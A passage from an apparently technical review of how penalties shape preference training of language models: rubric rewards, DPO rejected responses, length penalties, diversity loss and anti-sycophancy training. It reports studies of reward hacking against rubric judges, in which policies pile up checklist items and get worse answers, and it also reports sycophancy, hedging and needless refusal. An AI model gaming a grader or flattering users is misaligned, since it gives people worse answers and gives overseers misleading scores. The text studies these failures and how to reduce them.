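
This is Pan and colleagues' formula with π_w set to π_ref, solved for the rejected responses. The table applies it to a model that writes too many tactless messages.

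| Share of messages (%) | Tactless | Plain | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, and so the chosen responses | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Desired policy | 2 | 68 | 30 |
| Ideal rejected responses, β = 1 | 72.6 | 26.2 | 1.2 |
| Ideal rejected responses, β = 0.1 | 24.1 | 67.3 | 8.6 |

At a typical β of 0.1, the ideal rejected messages are only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and about one in twelve of the rejected messages is excellent. DPO raises the ratio between a message's probabilities in the two groups to the power 1/β, which here is ten, so a small difference between the groups is enough to reach the desired policy.

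Won and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that DPO recovers the desired policy under these conditions. The formula is hard to use because the developer must know the desired policy's probabilities in advance. It also describes the end of training. Xiao and colleagues used a β of 0.01 for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Under the formula, the groups of chosen and rejected responses should be nearly identical at that value. Yet the pairs with the closest scores gave the worst results, probably because a short training run on noisy pairs requires more contrast than the formula specifies.

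### Differences between the experiments

| | Xiao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | General instructions | General instructions | Mathematics | Code and mathematics |
| Chosen responses | Policy's own | Several sources | Correct solutions | Verified answers from stronger models |
| Judge of quality | ArmoRM | Skywork | ChatGPT | Tests and answer checkers |
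| Best rejected responses | Near μ − 2σ | Worst of five, by a small margin | Moderately bad | Failures from smaller models |

The studies may disagree about how much rejected responses matter partly because their chosen responses came from different sources. Pan and colleagues' policy could learn new strengths by imitating responses it hadn't generated itself. Xiao and colleagues' policies learned only from their own samples, so they depended more on the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair.

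Evidence on the value of the policy's own failures is mixed. They helped Pan and colleagues' model in general conversation, but Cai and colleagues got better results in code with failures from smaller models. Cai and colleagues also found that rejected programs worked better when the student model gave them a lower probability, with success rates of 63.1 against 61.9 per cent for one source. This does not necessarily contradict the warning about squeezing, because the rejected programs were still recognisable attempts at the task, and training also raised the probability of the correct program paired with each one. Using gibberish as the rejected response added little beyond further training on the chosen programs.

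None of the four experiments tests these choices specifically on stories or emotional support, where a moderately bad response may be only a little duller than the chosen one.

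## Penalties written as rules and rubrics

A developer can describe a fault in writing instead of relying on rejected examples that contain it. For condolence messages, the description might be "the message suggests that the family could have prevented the death", and a judge model would check every response for it. Rubrics usually list such faults alongside the merits of a good response, so the developer has to decide how a fault counts against those merits.

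### Buying back a serious fault

The most common choice is a weighted sum, in which merits have positive weights and faults have negative ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine, science, dialogue and writing, gives the standard formula. The judge sets s_i to 1 if the response meets the description in criterion i and to 0 otherwise, and w_i is that criterion's weight:

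R = (sum of w_i × s_i) / (sum of the positive weights), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give points for every fault the response avoids:

R = (weights of merits present + weights of faults avoided, without the minus sign) / (sum of all weights, without minus signs)

For responses to the same prompt, the second reward is the first one multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. GRPO's normalisation removes both constants, so the two formulas give the same advantages unless the first one reaches its lower limit. Above that limit, taking off 5 points for blaming the family has the same effect as awarding 5 points for not blaming them. Under the first formula, once a message's deductions exceed its points, further faults don't lower its reward.

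Suppose a rubric for a condolence message gives 2 points for expressing sorrow, 2 for using the dead woman's name, 3 for recalling something about her, 2 for a specific offer of help and 1 for mentioning the rest of the family. It takes off 5 points for blaming the family. The table shows four messages and their GRPO advantages under this deduction and two other designs explained below.

| Message | Points for merits | Reward with deduction | Advantage with deduction | Advantage with gate | Advantage with RLMR |
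|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and kind | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Fuller and kind | 7 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| Has every merit, blames the family | 10 | 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.93 | −0.17 |
| Expresses sorrow, blames the family | 2 | 0 | −1.57 | −0.93 | −1.54 |

Even after the deduction, the third message scores higher than the short, kind one, so training makes it more likely. Its offer of help and its mention of the family are easy to write, and together with the memory they earn more points than the blame loses. A deduction of 7 would put it below the short message, but a longer rubric with more easy points would put it back above. A deduction of 10 would cancel everything the message could earn.

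### Cancelling all credit

A gate cancels all credit if a response has a particular fault. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A pitfall is a common hallucination or reasoning trap. Meeting the first three kinds of criteria earns partial credit according to their weights. If the judge confirms that a response fell into a pitfall, the response loses its credit for both the final answer and the criteria it met.

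In the condolence example, the gate would give both messages that blame the family a score of 0, whatever their merits. This puts them below the group's average, but the scores don't show which of the two is better written. If every message in a group triggers the gate, GRPO provides no training signal from that group.

A gate also increases the harm done by the judge's false alarms. If a rubric has five pitfalls and the judge wrongly confirms each one 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 10 per cent of faultless responses lose all their credit. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the share is 23 per cent. A gate therefore suits a pitfall such as a wrong name better than one such as a cold tone, which judges are more likely to get wrong.

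Tian and colleagues' model averaged 68.04 on four tests of general and academic questions, compared with 66.25 for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. Their main ablation changes how credit for the merits reaches individual tokens, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

### A penalty calculated for each group

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a penalty specifically for creative writing. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scores the quality of each text, and a second model checks whether the text follows explicit constraints such as word limits, formats and required phrases. In one example, the user asks for a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the opening and closing sentences. A policy trained only on the quality score wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening.

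Averaging the quality score with a pass-or-fail score for the constraints doesn't reliably penalise violations. Suppose three of four texts break a constraint and have quality scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, while the fourth follows it and has a quality score of 0.5. The averages are 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.75. The first text's average is above the group's mean of 0.36, so training makes that text more likely despite its violation.

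RLMR instead calculates a penalty δ for each group and subtracts it from every text that breaks a constraint. If k of the n texts do so, r_max is the highest quality score among them, and γ is the smallest distance below the mean at which they may end up, then

δ ≥ (n × r_max + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Subtracting δ from the scores of the k texts that break a constraint also lowers the group's mean by kδ/n, so each of these texts falls by only (1 − k/n)δ relative to the mean. The formula sets δ so that the best of them ends up γ below the new mean. The others end up lower still, so all k texts get a negative advantage.

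For the condolence messages, let the constraint be "does not blame the family" and the quality score be a tenth of the points for merits. A γ of 0.1 then requires a penalty of 1.05, which gives adjusted scores of 0.4, 0.7, −0.05 and −0.85. Unlike the gate, RLMR preserves the order of the two blaming messages. But it guarantees only the sign of the advantage, and the better-written blaming message gets an advantage of just −0.17. A larger γ would strengthen the penalty. If all the messages break the constraint, n − k is zero and no penalty can separate them, so RLMR discards such groups.

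The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing quality. The WriteEval score is the percentage of times the model's answer beats the one experts chose from the answers of six strong models. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well the model follows instructions.

| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval (%) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
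| None | 6.14 | 3.93 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 7.95 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.24 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR without filtering groups | 7.34 | 9.31 | 77.83 | 87.14 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

On WritingBench, most of RLMR's advantage over the averaging policy comes from discarding uninformative groups, which adds 0.59 points. The new penalty alone adds 0.21. The penalty accounts for more of the improvement on the other three tests. Human evaluators compared texts for 200 prompts, with ties allowed. They preferred RLMR's texts to the quality-only policy's 45.5 per cent of the time and to the averaging policy's 33.5 per cent. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75 per cent, which matches neither figure.

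Liao and colleagues treat partial compliance as complete failure, so a story one word over the limit gets the same penalty as one that ignores the limit. Their constraints also come from the user's request, so a tactless line breaks none of them unless the user ruled it out.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effects of training a policy against a rubric for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, using rubrics from the public collection RubricHub. They used two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in score came from the judges.

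The weak judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. Its most common error was giving credit when the panel did not, which happened on 10 per cent of medical criteria and 20 per cent of scientific ones. The strong judge matched the panel on 92 per cent of criteria in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the weighted share of a policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. Part of the increase may be an artefact of the measure, because once a policy stops improving, more of its new credits are chance fluctuations. But the weak-judge policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate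 medical test, where its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277. The strong-judge policy finished at 0.316.

The undeserved credits fell into three groups. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only one part of a criterion that had several. In 35 per cent, it inferred something that the response never stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors. For a criterion such as "names the grandmother and recalls something specific about her", a judge might accept her name alone, or a general remark that she was loved.

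Some of the credits counted as the strong judge's remaining errors were probably deserved, because the panel that rejected them also makes mistakes. On a separate set of responses labelled by experts, the strong judge matched the labels about as well as the panel members did.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being given it. Within each run, changes in the gap tracked the panel's score with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the score's peak.

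### When the rubric leaves out the fault

Even with the strong judge, the medical run had a second problem. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but those who judged without it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. (The paper's table of majority votes, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3 and 82.2 per cent.) The judges without the rubric also rated both models on a scale from 1 to 7.

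| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had general instructions but no rubric for the particular question. Their prompt defined conciseness and the other qualities, and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That instruction favours the original model, so the size of the reversal depends partly on it. All three judges still agreed on the direction of the changes.

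Mahmoud and colleagues link the decline to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to things that should be present, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent to things that should be absent, such as false statements. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among responses to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer and to make more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of claims that were false hardly varied with how many presence criteria a response satisfied, so the extra errors seem to have come mostly from making more claims.

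The researchers stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not train a policy on rubrics that gave more weight to faults, and they ran each configuration only once. When they repeated the analysis with HealthBench's rubrics, in which 22.5 per cent of the weight concerns absence, they found a smaller decline in overall quality, of 0.24 points. This doesn't show that a more balanced rubric would have helped, because the policy had been trained on the RubricHub criteria.

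### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that much of the damage comes from adding up the criteria and would occur even if their wording stayed the same. It trained Qwen3-4B with the weighted sum on RubricHub's medical prompts. The model's coverage, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, as scored on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

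Tests before training showed that the reward favored naming checklist items over giving important advice. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

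Their alternative, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training, each covering one phase of a task. A group's combined weight counts only if every criterion in the group holds, so the value of satisfying one more criterion depends on how likely the others are to hold. If two other criteria each hold 90 per cent of the time, independently, satisfying the third is worth 81 per cent of the group's weight on average, compared with 9 per cent if they each hold 30 per cent of the time.

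For the condolence rubric, one group might contain expressing sorrow, using the name and not blaming the family, with a combined weight of 9. A second group could contain recalling something about the woman, and a third could contain offering help and mentioning the family, each group with a weight of 3. The four messages in the table would then score 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The message that has every merit but blames the family would score lower than the short, kind one. It would still get credit from the other two groups, and it could score higher under a rubric with more groups.

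ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which states a fault that cancels the group's credit. In medicine, one such fault is delaying urgent care. The table shows the results, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Medical training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
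| Weighted sum with a shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which supports the paper's argument about addition. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important faults, could account for much of the rest. Failure clauses add such faults to the rubrics, although the 2.3 points they contributed are within the variation between runs. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric in medicine, perhaps because the judge could then also mark a response down for faults nobody listed.

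None of the reinforcement-learning rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. Supervised training on RubricHub's example responses raised it to 66.3, so the prompts and example responses did not cause the decline.

Training with the weighted sum raised the study's measure of appropriateness by 16 points in writing, but lowered it by 29 in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue. In blind comparisons of written pieces, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time. The researchers call the improvement unexplained, but one likely reason is that merely naming a checklist item earned almost nothing in writing. ProRubric still did better than the weighted sum on a creative-writing test, scoring 37.7 against 35.0 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 43.1 against 38.9 with the 8-billion one. With the larger model, supervised training scored slightly higher than both,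 at 43.8.

### Charging for length

These rewards often produce long responses. When Liao and colleagues trained a policy on writing quality alone, its texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. A length penalty seems an obvious remedy. A developer could subtract a small amount from the reward for every word or treat a maximum length as a constraint.

A per-word penalty discourages padding only if it exceeds the reward that the padding earns. Suppose mentioning an extra merit takes 60 words and adds 0.10 to the reward. At a penalty of 0.001 per word, the policy still gains 0.04, but at 0.002 it loses 0.02. The same penalty applies to a 60-word memory of the dead woman that her family would treasure, so it removes good and bad material alike unless the other criteria score them differently.

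GRPO amplifies small differences between nearly tied responses, so even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. If four condolence messages have the same rubric score and contain 100, 110, 120 and 130 words, length alone determines their advantages, which are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any per-word penalty above zero. Rubrics often give good responses the same total, so a length penalty meant only to break ties could determine most of what the policy learns from its best responses.

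The study behind ProRubric halved the maximum response length during training with the weighted sum. Answers became 42 per cent shorter, but appropriateness hardly changed, at 27.1 compared with 26.0. Apparently, the shorter answers still included the wrong content. A penalty that increases gradually with each word might work differently, but it would leave the same incentive to earn the rubric's easy points over its difficult ones.

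### Deducting from full marks

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, take another approach, in which every working response starts with full marks and can only lose them. Their task is to write small interactive web applications. An application with invalid code scores 0, and one that cannot run scores 0.1. If it passes those checks, a judge lists its faults, and the reward is

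R = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − sum of penalties)

Each penalty depends on how important the requirement is and how badly the application fails it. The penalty is 0.35 for a missing core feature, 0.25 for one that doesn't work and 0.08 for one with a minor defect. For visual effects, the corresponding penalties are 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02. An application that lacks one core feature scores 0.72, and the policy can't make up the loss by adding features that nobody requested. But the same design would give full marks to a dull condolence message with no faults, so it wouldn't reward the policy for writing a better one.

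The judge also identifies the code responsible for each fault. If a response has a negative advantage, training multiplies the penalty on that code by 3 and the penalty on related code by 1.5. If the response has a positive advantage, the faulty code keeps its normal weight and the rest gets a weight of 1.2. The table shows the share of tests passed on MiniAppBench, averaged over eight evaluations of each model.

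| Training | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.85 |
| Reward of 1 for a faultless application, otherwise 0 | 27.00 |
| Graded deductions | 33.00 |
| Graded deductions, faulty code always penalised | 37.00 |
| Graded deductions and token weights that depend on the advantage | 41.25 |

The policy learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, which a response lost for any fault. With deductions, it could learn from applications that were partly right. Penalising the faulty code even in above-average responses helped, but less than letting the advantage set the direction of the update. Jin and colleagues suggest that the unconditional penalty can conflict with the comparison between responses.

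The token weights also make the updates larger overall, because they aren't rescaled to average 1. A run using uniform weights with the same average would show how much of the last gain comes from locating the faults. In the earlier example of a 200-token message with a 10-token tactless line, tripling the penalty on that line raises its share of the total from 5 per cent to 14, so most of the penalty would still fall on other words. A judge could probably point to a tactless line in a condolence message, but dullness can't be traced to particular words.

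### Faults nobody has listed

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics list few faults because merits are easier to list. A rubric can list the facts that a medical answer should mention, but there are far more ways for the answer to be misleading, bloated or slightly false. A condolence message should express sorrow and perhaps recall the dead person, but it could go wrong by comparing the death to that of a pet, promising an atheist a reunion in heaven, or dwelling on the writer's own grief.

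Checking for faults is also harder than checking for merits. A judge can confirm that a message offers help by finding one sentence, but to confirm that nothing in it is hurtful, the judge has to consider every sentence and know something about the reader. Developers who derive criteria from a good reference answer, as Tian and colleagues do, can see its merits but not the mistakes its writer avoided. Some faults are also hard to describe, just as written criteria captured only part of readers' taste in stories.

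Many faults become visible only when a policy starts to produce them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argue for updating rubrics during training, since a fixed rubric can't cover new habits, but leave this to future work. In *Chasing the Tail*, rubrics refined by comparing strong responses delayed over-optimisation, which gives the idea some indirect support. Neither paper shows that adding newly discovered faults to a rubric during training keeps a policy from developing others.

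The timing of an update matters too. If a developer adds a penalty for padding after the policy has begun to pad every message, the penalty lowers every score in the group equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. It can change the policy only if some sampled messages are still unpadded or the judge can distinguish a little padding from a lot.

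## How penalties change what the model writes

Preference training usually makes people like a model's writing more, but researchers have found that it also leads models to repeat themselves, hedge and flatter. It is hard to show that penalties cause any of these changes, because nearly every training method makes some responses more likely and others less likely. Testing the effect of penalties alone would require two training runs that differ only in their penalties. Zhu and colleagues made such a comparison in mathematics, but none of the studies of writing and conversation described here did.

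### Ten answers to one prompt

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt. For each of 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", they sampled ten answers from each of 20 models. A classifier then grouped answers if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing another, so two stories with the same plot but different names count as one. The classifier matched human judgement on 79 of 100 test pairs.

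Their second measure, utility, combines variety with quality. Each new answer gets a reward model's score, converted to a scale from 1 to 10, and a repeated answer gets zero. Later answers count for less, on the assumption that a user asks for another one 80 per cent of the time. Ten copies of a condolence message graded 8 would have a utility of 1.8, while ten different messages, each graded 5, would have a utility of 5.

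| Model | Different answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts. These were more varied than most models' answers, even though the writers all worked or studied at the same university.

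The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of penalties, because all 20 models had already had some form of alignment training and they also differ in size and data. A small model may give varied answers simply because it is less certain what to write, and the low utility of the smallest Llama model suggests that many of its answers were poor.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found repetition both within and between models. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts and converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between embeddings is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. The average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical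 motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. The original baseline was the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61 per cent of all pairs were above 0.8, with a sampling method intended to increase variety, so the excess is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

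Some of the repetition is visible without embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared time to a river. However, people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer's group tried to collect human answers from crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

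### Which stage of training reduces variety

Comparing a model before and after preference training gives better evidence about the cause. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) summarise earlier comparisons in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. One study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety compared with supervised fine-tuning, and another found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, got answers that all meant the same thing. Consistent answers to a factual question can be desirable, so that figure doesn't apply directly to stories.

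*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently reduce the variety of a model's outputs. Depending on the model and the data, outputs can be too uniform or too varied, and fine-tuning can correct either problem.

Preference training therefore seems to cause much of the loss of variety. But every DPO update rewards one response and penalises another, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of reward and penalty. The clearest evidence still comes from mathematics, where a model trained only on rewards quickly lost variety, while one trained only on penalties kept most of it.

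### Four causes that can act together

The first proposed cause is typicality bias, annotators' preference for familiar responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that annotators favour responses that are more likely under a base model, even among responses matched for correctness. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would keep this bias, and collecting more preferences would not remove it.

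The earlier formula for the policy that balances reward against a KL penalty shows what follows. Suppose a reward consists of a response's quality plus a bonus of a × log π_ref(y) for familiarity. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) × e^(quality/β)

In the earlier example, "sorry", "sad" and "shocked" start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the three words are equally good and a equals β, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. Halving β gives 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. Without the bonus, the probabilities would not change.

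The KL penalty, the second candidate, therefore doesn't reduce variety in this example, and variety falls further as developers weaken the penalty. A weak KL penalty also magnifies biases unrelated to familiarity. If a reward model consistently scores one of two equally good and equally likely messages 0.1 higher, that message becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β at 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β at 0.01.

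The third candidate is errors of this sort in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 responses and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The ratings and scores agreed less for responses of similar quality. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because any correlation tends to weaken when the human ratings barely differ. But the reward model still ranks these responses, so training penalises some that readers like just as much as the others.

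The last candidate explanation is the squeezing effect, which could reduce variety even if the reward model were perfect. It is consistent with the mathematics result, because the effect is weaker when training penalises the policy's own samples.

None of these explanations easily accounts for why recent models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that the name is uncommon in literature, in web data and even in post-training data. The post-training data for the open model OLMo 3 included 78,958 stories. Only about 3,053 of them contained Elias or one of the other unusual words that mark these stories, yet they had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote. Squeezing and typicality bias both favour what is already likely, so they could explain this only if an earlier stage of training had made Elias likely.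 The paper suggests another possibility for future work, that alignment favours lighthouse stories because their subject matter is safe.

Developers have tried to counter the loss of variety by changing which responses training favors. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), one method, DivPO, keeps responses that are both good and rare, while another gives unusual answers more weight in the training objective. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. These methods change the penalties as well as the rewards. If being common helps determine which response is penalized, a good condolence message can receive a penalty merely for resembling the others, which makes sense only for users who want several to choose from.

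### Hedging, refusal and length

Penalties can push a model towards saying very little, because short, noncommittal answers give a judge little to penalise. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) describe this happening in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, in an early version of their training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the evidence. By step 400, the model's answers had become noncommittal and averaged fewer than 60 tokens. They all earned similar rewards, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from. The researchers stopped the collapse by giving no reward to answers under 60 words, strengthening the KL penalty and adding a round of supervised training first.

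In this example, the model both hedged and gave short answers under a reward that included penalties. The penalties may not have caused this, because Mohsin and colleagues changed several parts of the training to fix the problem. Under rubrics that mostly list merits, responses get longer instead.

A habit of hedging can also take over a creative task. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) includes a DPO model's response to a request for a story in the style of Don DeLillo about immortal cats in a New York apartment building. The response calls itself a "tentative, arguably initial draft", adds that experts disagree about DeLillo's style, and eventually turns into strings of dashes. We can't tell from one sample how often this happens, or whether training had rewarded cautious answers or penalised confident ones.

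Needless refusal could arise in the same way as the short hedges. A model that declines to write a dark joke for a funeral can't write a hurtful one, so a reward that only penalises hurtful lines would favour the refusal. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, however, training on contrasting responses made models refuse less. Whether a model refuses more or less seems to depend on which responses training contrasts with refusals, and a developer can't predict it from the number of penalties.

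### Training a model not to give in

In the best-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. The following month, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

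The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-down clicks, or even of all the clicks together, because the update also included memory changes and newer data. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, the earlier training had only outweighed the tendency to flatter without removing it, and a modest change in the mix of rewards brought it back.

Mohsin and colleagues tried to train against sycophancy more directly, by splitting the reward into parts. They built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. One question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The model receives evidence for or against the policy, and then a user who claims to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate says it would reduce poverty. For comparison, the researchers also recorded how the model answered with the same evidence but no pressure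 from the user.

A second model estimates whether one text contradicts another or follows from it. The reward uses these estimates in four ways:

- It rises if the answer doesn't contradict the answer given without pressure.
- It rises if the answer follows from that earlier answer, which should reflect the evidence.
- When the evidence opposes the user's opinion, it rises or falls depending on whether the answer takes the side of the evidence.
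- It falls if the answer contains hedging phrases or repeats the user's opinion.

Factual questions have a fifth part for correctness. The researchers then trained several models with GRPO. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they repeated the training, leaving out a different part each time.

| Reward used for Llama 3.1 | Shift under pressure (lower is better) | Difference between answers to opposite evidence (higher is better) | Hedging and agreement (lower is better) |
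|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 0.031 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| Without resistance to pressure | 0.155 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| Without taking the side of the evidence | 0.037 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| Without the penalty for hedging and agreement | 0.034 | 0.419 | 0.287 |

The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of a penalty in conversation. Removing the penalty sharply increased hedging and agreement but barely changed the other measures. Before this training, the model scored 0.000 for hedging and agreement on factual questions and 0.071 on opinions. Training on the rest of the reward apparently introduced this fault, and the penalty prevented it.

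However, the experiment isolates the effect of judging responses on whether they agree, not the effect of using a penalty to do so, because in GRPO a bonus of the same size for not agreeing would have produced an identical model.

The score of 0.287 probably reflects hedging more than flattery. Mohsin and colleagues tested their measures on artificial answers that always agreed with the user, and these scored only 0.008 on this measure. The measure also uses the same phrase detector and second model as the reward, so the model was in effect trained to score well on it. Another measure, of faithfulness to the evidence, is unusable as reported because the main text treats a high score as good, but the fully sycophantic answers scored highest in the artificial test.

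SycophancyEval, an outside test, is more convincing. It includes questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, a kind of prompt that didn't appear in training. The table shows how often five models agreed with the wrong answer.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 78.1 | 61.2 |
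| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 80.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.4 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 74.8 | 58.9 |

All five improved by about 16 points but still gave in more than half the time. The improvement comes from the whole training procedure, including the supervised stage, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

### Fewer stock phrases and better stories

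Penalties aimed at a particular phrase can work well. *Antislop* (2025) trains a model to avoid overused expressions by comparing continuations at a single position. The rejected continuation is the first token of an unwanted phrase, and training lowers its probability until another token is more likely. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a suppression rate of about 90 per cent for this method, with a loss of quality under 1 per cent. Because the training uses preference pairs, it also makes the alternatives more likely. The method targets expressions the model uses often, and the earlier softmax example suggests that penalising these is most likely to spread probability among other words.

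For whole stories, *Rewarding Creativity* reports large gains in human preference. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, on roughly 5,000 examples built around excerpts from published novels. They then used the reasoning judge described earlier for reinforcement learning. In each group, one random story served as the reference. Stories that the judge ranked above it received +1, and the others received −1.

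This reward is crude on any single draw. If the third-best of eight stories is the reference, the fourth-best gets the same −1 as the worst. A different reference would change which stories get −1, so over many groups the average reward reflects a story's rank.

People compared the trained model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

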